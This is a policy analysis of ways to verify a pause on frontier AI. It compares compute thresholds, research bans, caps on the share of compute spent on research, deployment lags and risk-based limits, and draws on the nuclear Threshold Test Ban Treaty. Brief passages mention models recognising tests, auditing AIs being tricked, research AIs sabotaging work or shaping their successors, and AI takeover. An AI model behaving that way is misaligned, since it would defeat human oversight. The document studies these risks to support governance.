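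*Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) analyses the runs behind Moshi, a speech model from the French lab Kyutai. It found that 42 per cent of the runs took less than one GPU-day (one chip running for a day), and together these used a negligible share of the compute. But runs of less than one GPU-year used 60 per cent of the post-training compute. A GPU-year on an H100 at 40 per cent utilisation is about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. A monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP could therefore have missed more than half of Moshi's post-training compute while catching its largest pretraining runs.

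### Leaving everything below the limit free

The simplest rule lets developers run any experiment below the limit. It protects universities and small companies, and the verifier only has to look for runs above the limit. But it also lets a large company spend its whole computing budget on research. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. At $2 an hour per H100, a tenth of that would pay for about 3,600 runs just below 10²⁴ FLOP.

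Barnett considers a budget for each researcher or company over a fixed period, for example 10²¹ FLOP a month. One H100 at 40 per cent utilisation performs about that much computation in 29 days, so a university group with a single eight-chip server would use up its monthly budget in less than four days. The Transformer experiments would have used 4 per cent of one month's budget, while DeepMind's experiments on model size and training data would have used almost nine years' worth. A budget low enough to slow algorithmic research would also restrict small experiments.

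### Monitoring a middle band

MIRI's draft requires approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP and limits them to approved techniques. The coalition's technical body would approve some small changes in advance, so that developers could make them without waiting. Someone who found a better algorithm on a few chips would have to show it to an inspector before scaling it up on a monitored cluster.

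The lower end of this band largely determines the inspectors' workload. A cluster of 10,000 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation performs about 1.26 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, which it could divide in very different ways:

| Smallest run that inspectors check | Most such runs the cluster could do in a year |
|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 12 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 126 |
| 10²² FLOP | 12,600 |
| one GPU-day (3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP) | 3.65 million |

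A real site's runs would vary in size, so these are upper limits. Experts could study each run closely at 10²⁵ FLOP, but at 10²² one site could need 35 approvals a day, each signed by an American and a Chinese inspector. Software would then have to do most of the reading, and people would check only the cases it flagged.

### Banning some research at any scale

A third rule forbids certain research no matter how little compute it uses. Scher and colleagues write that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" but include a ban in their agreement for three reasons. Steady algorithmic progress would eventually make ordinary consumer computers dangerous. A sudden breakthrough could undermine the compute limits with little warning. An approach other than today's machine learning might need far less compute from the start.

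The draft restricts research that would "materially advance" AI towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. Restricted research includes better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways of training across scattered sites, advances in making AI chips, and more efficient chip designs. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, remains legal as long as it does not advance general abilities. The technical body would classify restricted work as controlled, which researchers may do under monitoring, or prohibited. Governments could not fund, host, teach or publish prohibited research, or help anyone else do it.

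American and Chinese officials would check compliance by interviewing researchers, tracking where former AI researchers work, and placing auditors in high-risk organisations. They could also demand access to a suspicious site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country, if the coalition's governing council agreed. Scher and colleagues think the number of people to watch is manageable. They count about 5,000 technical staff at leading AI companies and about 70,000 people at the main AI conferences, though tens of millions may have basic technical knowledge. They expect intelligence agencies to notice a large secret project, but a few researchers with ordinary hardware might escape attention.

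### Finding out what people are working on

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how governments could enforce such a ban, but does not decide which research it should cover. It lists 28 measures, including searches, sting operations and lie detectors, though Scher acknowledges that scientists have not shown lie detectors to be reliable. He considers whistleblowers and intelligence gathering the best ways to find secret projects. He cites the US Securities and Exchange Commission as a model for rewarding whistleblowers. It gives them 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

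For companies that declare their work, Scher favours automated checks. An AI system would read code, experiment logs and research documents and report only suspected violations, so inspectors would not have to see trade secrets. The inspectors would still need to know that the system had read everything, and that nobody had tricked it or trained it to overlook violations. Unexpectedly strong test results would be a reason to investigate, as in the search for undeclared runs. Scher does not treat them as proof, because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

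Inspectors would also check training runs on large clusters for unfamiliar methods. A secret group might invent an algorithm on a few chips but then need a monitored cluster to get its full benefit. This check is probably the most useful link between a research ban and a compute limit, because inspectors would not have to find the original experiment. The check fails if the group has a large hidden data centre, or if the new algorithm works well enough on a small one.

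Hidden chips are the hardest problem. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of 8 H100s, which would have been enough for about half of the innovations Barnett studied. He relies partly on deterrence, and guesses that criminal penalties and the loss of investment would reduce frontier research to 1 to 10 per cent of its previous level. When efficiency triples every year, the compute a model needs falls a hundredfold in 4.2 years. If progress slowed in proportion to research, the same fall would take 42 to 420 years. Scher calls his guess speculative, and overall he is uncertain how easily countries could verify a ban.

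That guess also depends on people doing the research. Scher notes that once AI systems can do most of it, a secret project needs only chips and a copy of a capable model. Such a project would have few human staff who could be interviewed at conferences or become whistleblowers. Claude Opus 5.5 already uses experimental compute more efficiently than human experts on some research tasks, so the scarcity of skilled researchers would help a ban adopted now less than one adopted a few years ago.

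### Freedom, boundaries and safety work

A ban on teaching or publishing ideas conflicts directly with scientific freedom. Since 1946, US law has treated information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment someone creates it, but whether the government can apply this to private citizens remains unsettled. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. Scher warns that governments could misuse research monitoring for political repression or to suppress legitimate science.

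Scher and colleagues answer that the present course carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule, because a handful of people might control superintelligence. This argument persuades only people who think superintelligence is a serious prospect. Others will see the ban as a certain loss of freedom to prevent something that may never happen.

Because the boundaries are unclear, even researchers who accept the ban's purpose would have trouble knowing beforehand what was legal. Google researchers introduced the Transformer as a method for machine translation, and the usual way of splitting text into tokens also came from translation research. Under MIRI's draft, both could have started as permitted work on an application. The draft provides secure channels for reporting accidental discoveries and lets the technical body's director change the boundary immediately for 30 days. Inspectors could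 use these measures to contain some discoveries after the fact. Scher suggests that researchers register their plans in advance, but concedes that the effects of research are inherently difficult to predict.

A broad ban could also stop the safety work that a pause is supposed to allow. For example, researchers train models in order to study deception, and a verifier may need to fine-tune a model to reveal its hidden abilities. MIRI's draft does not restrict safety research as such, and it lets the technical body exempt safety evaluations from the compute limits. The difficult cases are methods that make a model both more reliable and more capable. A regulator could classify these as controlled and allow them under supervision, but inspectors would then have to judge the likely results of each project.

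Companies can also shift the balance of their research without changing their compute. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post says that Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities work to alignment and safety. A verifier who looked only at training runs would miss this change, but auditors inside the company could ask what those researchers now do.

### Progress without new training

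Tools such as Claude Code make a model more useful without further training. Developers can also write better instructions, improve the agent software that plans a model's work, or check its answers automatically. If a reliable test can recognise correct solutions, a model that solves a problem half the time will solve it 75 per cent of the time when given two independent attempts, and 88 per cent of the time when given three.

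These gains have limits. Many tasks have no reliable automatic test, more attempts use more computing power, and better software can't always make up for what a model lacks. But in the forecasts for SWE-bench Verified, the best agents score 33 points higher than simple ones, which suggests that a pause on training could leave much room for improvement.

MIRI's draft is unclear about whether it restricts work on agents. The clause on improving general-purpose AI mentions only training methods, but the accompanying notes say the ban should also cover algorithms used in inference. If the ban covers those algorithms, an ordinary programmer improving an agent might be doing restricted research. Otherwise, a company could keep improving capabilities by moving its researchers from training to agents.

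Scher proposes two checks that could help. Software could search users' requests and the model's outputs for forbidden research, or chips could run only approved models. He points out that users may disguise their requests, and that software locks on films and music have a poor record. Both checks also work only on monitored chips, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training one.

A narrower rule would restrict which models may do AI research. Anthropic has committed to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for AI research, and Amodei proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by about four months. Their figures come from the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, in which research continues during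 the wait with the previous, only slightly weaker AI model. An auditor would need to check a model's age and the company's records of which models its researchers used, but would not have to judge the purpose of each experiment.

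## Limiting the share of computing power spent on AI research

A company can obey a limit on the size of each training run and still use most of its computing power for research. Another kind of rule limits the share of the company's total computing power that goes to capabilities R&D, whatever the size of each run. Capabilities R&D is the research, training and data work that makes AI systems more capable. The company can use the rest of its computing power to serve customers or study safety.

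### Inference only

The strictest version sets the research share at zero, so all of a company's chips must either run existing models for outside customers or sit idle. The AI Futures Project proposed this in August 2026 as a stopgap until the government had rules under which training could resume.

An inference-only rule is simple to state. It forbids all training, so it needs no FLOP threshold, capability test or judgement about an experiment's purpose. The rule must also limit inference to outside customers, because a company that could run models for its own use could use thousands of copies to design a successor or write training data for it.

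Some AI progress would continue under such a limit. The AI Futures Project warns that companies might stockpile generated data for later training, and that engineers would keep finding ways to run models more efficiently. A company could also have a customer generate training data and send it back. To prevent this, the project proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' conversations. If the pause is temporary, the agreement would have to outlast it, or companies could save the conversations and train on them after the pause.

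Like a freeze on weights, a strict version of the rule blocks safety fixes. It also forbids a company from testing its own models for dangerous abilities, because testing is internal use. An exemption for safety work would solve this, but someone would have to decide what counts as safety work.

*Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) describes methods that could show that monitored chips run only permitted models. One is sampled recomputation, in which the verifier reruns randomly chosen recorded jobs and compares the outputs. If 1 per cent of the records were false, rerunning 500 jobs would have a 99 per cent chance of exposing at least one false record. Another is the zero-knowledge proof, which lets a company prove mathematically that it ran a certain computation without revealing the data. Both methods apply only to declared work, so the verifier would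 still have to account for undeclared computation.

Lui thinks this research is worth doing but cautions against putting all or most technical and political effort into it. She describes an alternative, training verification, which checks that training stays within agreed limits, such as a FLOP cap. This is arguably harder, but it would allow some training to continue. If verifiers could recognise only inference, governments could end a pause only by dropping the ban on training altogether, not by relaxing it in stages. *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's longer-term plan, would start with inference checks and add verified training later.

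*Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that none of these technical tools is ready to use. A treaty to pause training today would therefore probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would allow the data centres to run again.

### Disclosures every two weeks

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a nonzero cap on research that depends on regular, audited reports. Each company would log every job its chips run, with the GPU-hours, chip type and time. For a research job, the log would also include the owner, code and data, any AI agent that started the job, and any further jobs the research job started. For a customer's request, it would include the account, the model, the number of tokens, whether the output later fed into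 training, and the conversation itself, unless the company has agreed not to keep the customer's data.

The company would then convert all its GPU-hours into a common unit, such as hours on an H100. The conversion ratio can determine whether the company complies with a cap. Suppose a company uses 10,000 new chips for research and 90,000 H100s for customers, and the cap is 15 per cent. If a new chip counts as 1.5 H100s, research takes 15,000 of 105,000 units, or 14 per cent. If it counts as two, research takes 20,000 of 110,000, or 18 per cent. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish the ratios they use.

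Next, AI systems and human reviewers would sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. The company would also estimate how much of its hardware was idle, including spares and new racks it had not started using. Dean and Larsen give two examples of the result, one for a company without a cap and one for a company that has moved compute out of research:

| Use of compute | Without a cap | After reallocation |
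|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Serving customers, with outputs later used for training | 2% | 1% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 19% |
| Other R&D, such as safety research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Customer outputs that the company trains on count as capabilities work, so the capabilities share is 66 per cent in the first example and 20 per cent in the second.

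The company would publish a breakdown like this every two weeks or so, with its method, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe perhaps 30 of its non-capabilities projects, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they used. With 30 independent draws, a project that took 10 per cent of the non-capabilities compute would have a 96 per cent chance of appearing in a given report. A project that took 1 per cent would have a 26 per cent chance, rising to 84 per cent over six reports. A company might therefore pass off a small capabilities project as safety research for a few weeks, but it would probably have to describe a large one in the first report.

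An outside auditor would verify each report. Dean and Larsen would first put the disclosures in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires, then move them as soon as possible to a channel with real liability, such as financial reports. They expect this to prompt a lot of internal checking, because chief executives and boards would want to be sure they were not lying.

### What a 15 per cent cap would achieve

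Larsen and Dean (2026), in the version of the proposal on the AI Futures Project's blog, roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems improve AI at a rapidly increasing rate. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the time to set up something more durable.

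The estimate assumes that the cap starts almost immediately and that companies keep to it. It also depends on how much research slows down when it has less compute, which nobody knows well. Tadepalli's formula, which raises research compute to the power of 0.45, gives a rough idea. If the company in the first example cut research from 66 to 15 per cent of its compute, its research compute would be divided by 4.4. With the same labour, its software progress would fall to about 51 per cent of the previous rate. The fall would be larger if AI agents did much of the research, because they run on the same chips.

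*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a model in which algorithmic progress depends on compute for experiments. If compute grows half as fast in this model, the length of tasks that AI systems can complete also grows half as fast. The assumption, which the paper describes as contestable, rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI keeps speeding up its own development without more chips. Anyone who expects that outcome would expect a compute cap to slow progress less.

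If progress does depend on growth in compute, a fixed percentage mostly causes a one-time delay, because the permitted amount grows with the company's total compute. If that total doubled every year, 15 per cent of it would equal the original 66 per cent in a little over two years. To slow progress for longer, a regulator would have to lower the percentage or limit the number of chips.

The rule also has to specify which chips count towards the total. If idle chips count, as in Dean and Larsen's examples, a company could increase its research allowance by buying cheap old chips and leaving them switched off. Adding 20 units of idle computing power to a total of 100 would raise a 15 per cent allowance from 15 units to 18. Excluding idle chips would remove this incentive.

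### Deciding what counts as capabilities work

Dean and Larsen count any work with a positive effect on capabilities, even if it also improves safety. They name four central kinds:

- experiments to improve algorithms and data
- generating or filtering data
- training more capable models
- running models inside the company to help with any of these

They concede that a precise definition is hard to give, but they think the exact line matters little as long as a company can't make large capability gains with its other internal compute.

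*How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) sets three requirements for a definition. First, restricting the activities it covers should substantially slow AI progress. Second, the restriction should still do so when companies adjust or relabel their work to avoid it. Third, reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to classify a given project, even if they disagree about how useful it is.

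The simplest definition that meets all three would count everything an AI company does. Westover and Sheffield prefer a narrower one because companies could use the remaining compute to improve safety, and because outside access to models spreads power and knowledge of what the models can do. They would exempt serving outside users, "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development". They suggest dropping one or both of the last two exemptions if auditors find the definition too difficult to apply.

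Auditors will make mistakes under any definition. Westover and Sheffield would rather auditors counted harmless work as capabilities work than missed work that speeds up AI progress. Suppose auditors mistake capabilities work that takes 5 per cent of a company's compute for safety research. Under a 15 per cent cap, the company can then use 20 per cent for capabilities, a third more than the rule allows. The opposite mistake doesn't weaken the pause, but it may reduce the amount of safety research. Safety research that auditors count as capabilities work has to compete with the company's most profitable projects for part of the 15 per cent, and managers may well cut it first.

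If a company fine-tunes a model to fill in a hospital's billing forms, the work looks like narrow product development, since it would hardly help anyone build a better model. If the company instead trains the model to write better software for all its customers, its own researchers also benefit, so the work should count towards the cap.

Another team trains a model to admit when it is unsure of an answer. This makes the model more trustworthy, but also a better research assistant. Under Dean and Larsen's wording, the project counts as capabilities work, because any capability benefit is enough. Whether it qualifies as a narrow safety activity would depend on how much the training improves the model's other work.

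In the last case, an engineer rewrites the software that runs a model so that each answer takes half as much compute. Customers get cheaper answers, but the company can also generate twice as many attempts during reinforcement learning. The project should count as AI research, but it would barely change the reported share because the engineer needs only a few chips to test the code. Westover and Sheffield treat activities that use little compute as negligible. That makes sense when adding up a company's compute, but such work can still lead to important discoveries, as Barnett's list of pretraining innovations shows.

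### Publishing safety research instead of judging it

The AI Futures Project proposes another way to handle mixed projects, without judging their purpose. Its August 2026 plan would require companies to use a minimum share of their compute for outside customers, for example 70 per cent, and another minimum for safety research, for example 25 per cent. That would leave 5 per cent for capabilities R&D. Companies would have to publish all code and results from the safety share, with limited exceptions, or donate the compute to safety nonprofits.

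Auditors would then check whether a company had published the work, without having to decide whether it was safety research. A company that used the safety share to improve its models would pay for all the compute but share the benefit with every competitor, so it would do better to use the 5 per cent for that work and keep the results to itself.

The project would start with a safety minimum of about 5 per cent, low enough to do little harm even if companies used all of it to advance capabilities. If the rule produced useful safety research without much capability progress, the government would raise the minimum to 25 per cent. With advance approval, companies could withhold some code, such as code that reveals a model's design, and researchers could ask auditors to allow other redactions. The auditors would see the complete records and make sure any capability progress became public.

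Even so, the project doesn't expect the separation to be perfect. In its forecasts, it assumes the safety share speeds up capabilities as much as another 5 per cent of the company's compute would, which raises the effective research share from 5 to 10 per cent.

If companies have to publish their safety research, they may keep their best production code out of safety experiments to avoid revealing it, and the results may then not apply well to their real models. The AI Futures Project acknowledges this trade-off. Publication also gives any capability gains to developers in other countries, including those that have not joined the pause. MIRI's draft treaty, by contrast, forbids the publication of prohibited research. As an alternative to publication, the AI Futures Project suggests that auditors privately verify the purpose of safety work and estimate how much it would improve the company's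 frontier models. The government could then adjust the safety minimum based on their findings.

A company with no customers could obey a 15 per cent cap on research by leaving most of its chips idle, but it could not obey a rule that at least 70 per cent of them be used to serve customers.

### Keeping new models out of research

Companies would have to wait before using a new model in AI research, because it may be better at that research than any of their staff or older models. The AI Futures Project's best guess for the length of this lag is nine months, though a company could sell the new model immediately.

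Besides slowing progress, the lag postpones the time when an AI system doing research could sabotage that research or shape its successor to serve its own aims. The public would probably get each model before the company's researchers could use it, which gives society time to react. The lag also has the most effect when progress is fastest, because a model nine months old is then furthest behind the newest one. The project forecasts that progress under the lag would be faster than under minimum compute shares at lower levels of capability, and slower at higher ones.

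Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes the wording of Anthropic's 14-day wait, which the company calls an experiment. The wait applies to each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities" and rules out using it for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". The 14 days begin after training, so the commitment does not clearly cover the use of a strong checkpoint while training continues. The phrase "aimed at" also makes the rule depend on the purpose of the research, so a project with mixed purposes could be classed as either allowed or forbidden.

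Häggström finds the offer hopelessly inadequate and compares it to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that self-improving AI would need six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days. If a company finished a new frontier model every three months, its researchers would still have the newest model about 85 per cent of the time under a 14-day wait. Under a nine-month lag, they would always be about three models behind.

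Lifland is less dismissive. He estimates from his modelling that a 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. That is more than he expects from Anthropic's pretraining delay. Amodei wants legislation to set the longer wait he proposes, 60 to 90 days, and to let an agency extend it. Lifland's median estimates for the longer wait are a delay of about two months for AI research and three and a half to five months for white-collar work. He assumes that the wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement to a model, which he calls generous.

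elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, rate a cap on research compute as about as good as a lag, or slightly better. Ignoring politics, they would combine the two, because a cap slows progress immediately while a lag has more long-term benefits. They also consider a freeze, which bars any model above a chosen capability level from AI research.

### What auditors have to see

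*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) divides the auditor's work into two tasks. The first is to confirm that the chips the auditor can see are doing what the company claims, which requires access to the job logs, the code and the people who wrote it. The second is to confirm that the company isn't using chips the auditor can't see, which requires an inventory of every chip the company owns or rents and a way to find work it has passed to another firm.

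A lag on new models requires nearly the same access. The auditor has to check that no internal job uses a restricted model, and that the company isn't evading the lag by using a competitor's newest model or by having an outside customer do research with the restricted model and send back the results. Lifland argues that even a rule requiring approval for large training runs depends on these checks, since a company could otherwise do the training on hidden chips. He thinks a pause should slow software research as well as training runs, to limit the overhang.

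Dean and Larsen do not think their basic method is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a real cap would give companies strong reasons to cheat. Executives could lie, or staff could conspire without the executives' knowledge. Dean and Larsen worry most about companies doing research on outside compute or labeling capabilities work as something else. Either could happen without anyone explicitly lying, so they want companies to state in each report that they are doing neither.

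They argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent even under this pressure. If that means 6 per cent of a company's total compute, a company that reports a research share of 15 per cent might be using 21 per cent for research. To be confident that the true share was no higher than 15 per cent, a regulator would have to set the reported limit at 9 per cent. At Anthropic's recent rate of spending, an error of that size could hide about four runs of 10²⁶ FLOP every three months, so a cap on research share cannot replace a limit on individual runs.

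## Fixed limits on inputs compared with judgements of capability

An inspector who applies a FLOP cap mostly has to count operations, while an auditor who sorts research projects into capabilities and safety work has to judge each one. Lawyers call this the difference between rules and standards. A speed limit is a rule because drivers know what it forbids before they set out, whereas a ban on dangerous driving is a standard because a court decides afterwards what counted as dangerous.

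### Rules and standards

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares the costs of rules and standards. Rules usually cost more to create, because someone has to work out their content in advance. Standards usually cost more to follow and enforce, because people have to predict what a court would decide, and the court then has to decide it. People are also more likely to comply if they can cheaply find out what the law requires before they act. This matters a great deal for a pause, because a court ruling made after the training would come too late to prevent it.

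Writing a rule takes work once, however often regulators use it, while a standard takes work every time they apply it. Experts could not individually judge thousands of small runs at every large site. But only a few companies train frontier models, and each trains only a few a year, so experts could spend weeks on each model. The amount of work therefore favours fixed rules for small runs but allows for judgement about the largest.

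Kaplow separates how detailed a law is from when somebody decides its content. A limit on capability can therefore be a rule, meaning that its content is decided before developers act. For example, a pause could forbid any model that succeeds in 80 of 200 attacks on named test networks, with stated tools and a stated budget. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act's phrase "could lead to" superintelligence is a standard, because somebody must decide later what it covers. Limits on inputs can contain standards too, such as an exemption from a FLOP cap for "safety research".

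Any rule will forbid some harmless models and allow some dangerous ones. A FLOP cap would forbid a very large weather model that can't harm anyone, and would allow a small model that has learned hacking from a stronger one. A regulator applying a standard could avoid both errors but might make others through ignorance, bias or pressure. A rule leaves discretion to its drafters and whoever is allowed to revise the number, while a standard leaves it to the inspector or court in every case, where the developer can dispute each decision.

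### Compute as a filter or as a ban

In the 2024 paper *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler describe training compute as a very crude proxy for risk. More compute tends to lower a model's loss, models with lower loss tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to pose more risk, but none of these links is exact. Risk also depends on things outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well society can defend itself.

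They conclude that compute should serve only as an initial filter. Models above the threshold would get more scrutiny, and tests and risk assessments would determine which precautions the developer must take. Their general principle is that a crude measure should trigger light, provisional duties, while heavy, lasting ones need a more accurate measure. The EU's Digital Services Act uses such a filter. Online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users must assess the risks they create, but the number of users doesn't determine what they must change.

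A ban based on FLOP alone conflicts with this principle because it uses a crude measure to trigger the most drastic consequence. Heim and Koessler do allow some precautions based on compute, provided that developers can drop any that prove unnecessary. A temporary ban might qualify if it came with a workable way to lift it.

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, questioned in 2024 whether compute was a good guide to risk and warned that compute thresholds might soon be obsolete. Heim and Koessler replied that her critique raised relevant problems but lacked nuance about what thresholds are for. A threshold used as a filter doesn't have to measure risk precisely, since a false alarm leads only to more testing.

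Events since then support Hooker on obsolescence. Heim and Koessler expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually. They recommended counting only pretraining, because fine-tuning had added at most about 14 per cent to a model's compute in the cases they knew, apart from one small robotics model. Cursor's figures for Composer 2.5 are far above that, and a filter at 10²⁶ FLOP would have missed some of the frontier Claude models of 2026. Regulators can lower the filter, but it will then catch many more harmless models, which is tolerable if those models have to be tested but much less so if they are banned.

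MIRI bases its proposed ban on compute, measured in FLOP, though it accepts that compute is a poor proxy for capability. Its researchers would prefer to limit capability directly, but chose FLOP because rival governments could verify it. American and Chinese officials can both count chips, but each side would have reason to distrust the other's tests of a secret model.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, also points out that a compute cap forbids safe systems as well as dangerous ones, so the treaty needs a separate condition for raising it. A limit that forbade only dangerous systems could stay in force indefinitely. Finke still prefers the compute cap, which is easier to verify, because nobody has yet specified capability levels in a way that would stop developers from getting round them.

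### A limit on assessed risk

The AI Futures Project thinks the best arrangement in principle is a limit on risk itself. The government would appoint several outside assessors and give them the same access to a company as its employees have. Each would estimate the chance that the company's work over a coming period would lead to an existential catastrophe. The weighted average of their estimates would have to stay below a ceiling, for example 1 per cent a month. The assessors have to forecast because nobody can learn from a disaster that permanently ends human control.

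The project derives the 1 per cent figure from an example. The example assumes that, at full speed, it would take 18 months to get from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts at almost every mental task, and that the chance of an AI takeover would be 75 per cent. It also assumes that regulation could reduce that chance to about 40 per cent while the United States stayed ahead of China. Three companies that each ran a risk of 1 per cent a month would reach a combined 40 per cent in about 17 months. The project calls this ceiling enormously high. US aviation rules, by comparison, allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

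A limit on assessed risk would give companies a reason to take precautions that don't count under a FLOP cap. A company could lower its assessed risk by using safer algorithms that need ten times as much compute, or by withdrawing a model that it caught trying to influence its successor's aims. The limit would also slow companies most when their systems were most dangerous, whereas a fixed cap on research compute would add most of its delay earlier, while models are weaker.

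The project raises serious doubts about its own proposal. The proposal needs competent assessors, and METR's existing risk report contains no numerical estimates of the kind the limit requires. Companies would press assessors to find their systems safe, and a weak version of the scheme could displace limits that are harder to manipulate. A hostile government could also use it to punish a company it disliked. Comparing records can expose an official who takes a bribe to ignore excess compute, but it is much harder to prove that a risk estimate was biased.

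The choice of assessors could decide a case even if everyone acts in good faith. Suppose three assessors, weighted equally, put a company's monthly risk at 0.3, 0.6 and 1.8 per cent. The average is 0.9 per cent and the company may continue. If the government replaces the second assessor with one who estimates 1.2 per cent, the average rises to 1.1 per cent and the company has to stop, although nothing inside the company has changed.

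### The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests

A precise numerical limit can also lead to years of argument. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed on 3 July 1974, limited underground nuclear weapons tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

The 150-kiloton limit came from bargaining. *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007), a negotiator's memoir, recalls that the delegation left the figure to the two leaders and expected it to fall between 100 and 300 kilotons. According to van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, the US arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons, and Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, raised the offer before the Soviets could answer, because the defense secretary insisted on at least 150. Seismic stations abroad could have monitored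 any of the three limits. Van der Vink and Paine think the highest was chosen mainly because it interfered least with American weapons work.

Until the treaty took effect in 1976, both countries could carry out larger tests, and the American ones included prototypes with two to seven times the yield the treaty would allow. A companion treaty covered explosions for industrial purposes such as excavation, so that neither side could relabel a weapons test as industrial. It kept the 150-kiloton limit on each explosion but allowed groups of simultaneous explosions to total up to 1,500 kilotons. Both treaties allowed one or two slight, accidental breaches a year, under what became known as the "whoops" clause.

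The trouble lay in converting what instruments recorded into what the treaty limited. Seismologists measured an explosion's magnitude and calculated its yield from a formula:

magnitude = A + B × log(yield) + correction for the test site

The United States had worked out A and B mainly from its own tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground absorbs much of the seismic signal. The rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan absorbs less, so an explosion there produces a stronger signal than an equal one in Nevada. American scientists had known about this kind of error since a 1965 test in Alaska. Its announced yield was 80 kilotons, but the Nevada formula gave 300. With an error that large, a test of just over 40 kilotons would look like a violation.

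The US government accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations, and experts disagreed about the correction for geology used in estimating yields. The Heritage Foundation argued in *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* that the Carter administration had introduced the correction in 1977 to avoid a confrontation, and that it made tests that appeared to be about 300 kilotons count as legal. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, concluded that the accusations were wrong because they did not properly account for the geology. Van der Vink and Paine report that even with the best correction, a few Soviet tests came out above the 150-kiloton limit, but all were within the scatter expected from legal tests. The Alaskan test is very strong evidence that some correction was needed, whatever the administration's motives.

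The two countries had agreed to exchange data that would help settle the correction, including the yields of two tests for each geologically distinct area. But the exchange depended on ratification, and American senators hesitated to ratify the treaty because they did not trust anyone to measure whether tests stayed within its limit. The countries did not exchange the data until June 1988. By then some officials wanted a measurement taken at the test site. *Test ban compliance*, an article in *Science*, describes the American method, CORRTEX, which used a cable buried near the explosion to track its shock wave. After joint experiments with both methods, the treaty was ratified in December 1990, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

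Van der Vink and Paine blame the delay mainly on administrations that wanted to continue testing and exaggerated the uncertainty. Opponents of a compute limit could do the same, because an outside estimate of FLOP depends on an assumed utilisation rate. Governments could reduce the dispute if, before the limit takes effect, they calibrated each site with runs of known size and agreed on the error margin and how to convert measurements into FLOP. Detection would also be harder than under the test ban, because seismic stations around the world readily detect a 150-kiloton explosion, while a training run sends out no such signal.

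### One developer under every definition

Suppose a developer does four things in the first six months of a pause:

- It adds 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of pretraining to a model that it had trained with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.
- It runs forty experiments of 5 × 10²³ FLOP each, training small new models to test better methods.
- It distils the retrained model into a new one with 30 billion parameters, using 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, including the compute to generate the data.
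- It improves the agent software that plans the large model's work and connects it to tools.

The training adds up to 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The large model has 500 billion parameters, all active for every token. In a test of attacks on simulated company networks, the retrained model succeeds 36 per cent of the time with the old agent software and 43 per cent with the new. The developer has 50,000 H100s, which provide 219 million chip-hours in six months. At 40 per cent utilisation, the training takes 33 million of those chip-hours, and testing the agent software takes another 11 million.

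| Rule | Forbidden | Allowed | What the verifier has to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP of new compute per run | nothing | all four | chip logs for each run |
| MIRI's compute caps: 10²⁴ FLOP for new models, 10²³ for older ones | extra training, small model | experiments, with approval; agent software | chip logs, training code, a count of all chips |
| 10²⁶ FLOP for all of a model's own training | extra training | the rest | training records from before and during the pause |
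| 10²⁶ FLOP for a model and its teachers | extra training, small model | experiments, agent software | the same, and the origin of all training data |
| 10²⁶ FLOP for the whole developer in any 12 months | nothing so far | all four | all training on all chips |
| Additions of up to a third of a model's original compute | nothing | all four | original compute, and logs since a registered checkpoint |
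| Freeze on existing weights | extra training | the rest | hashes of the weights, and any copies |
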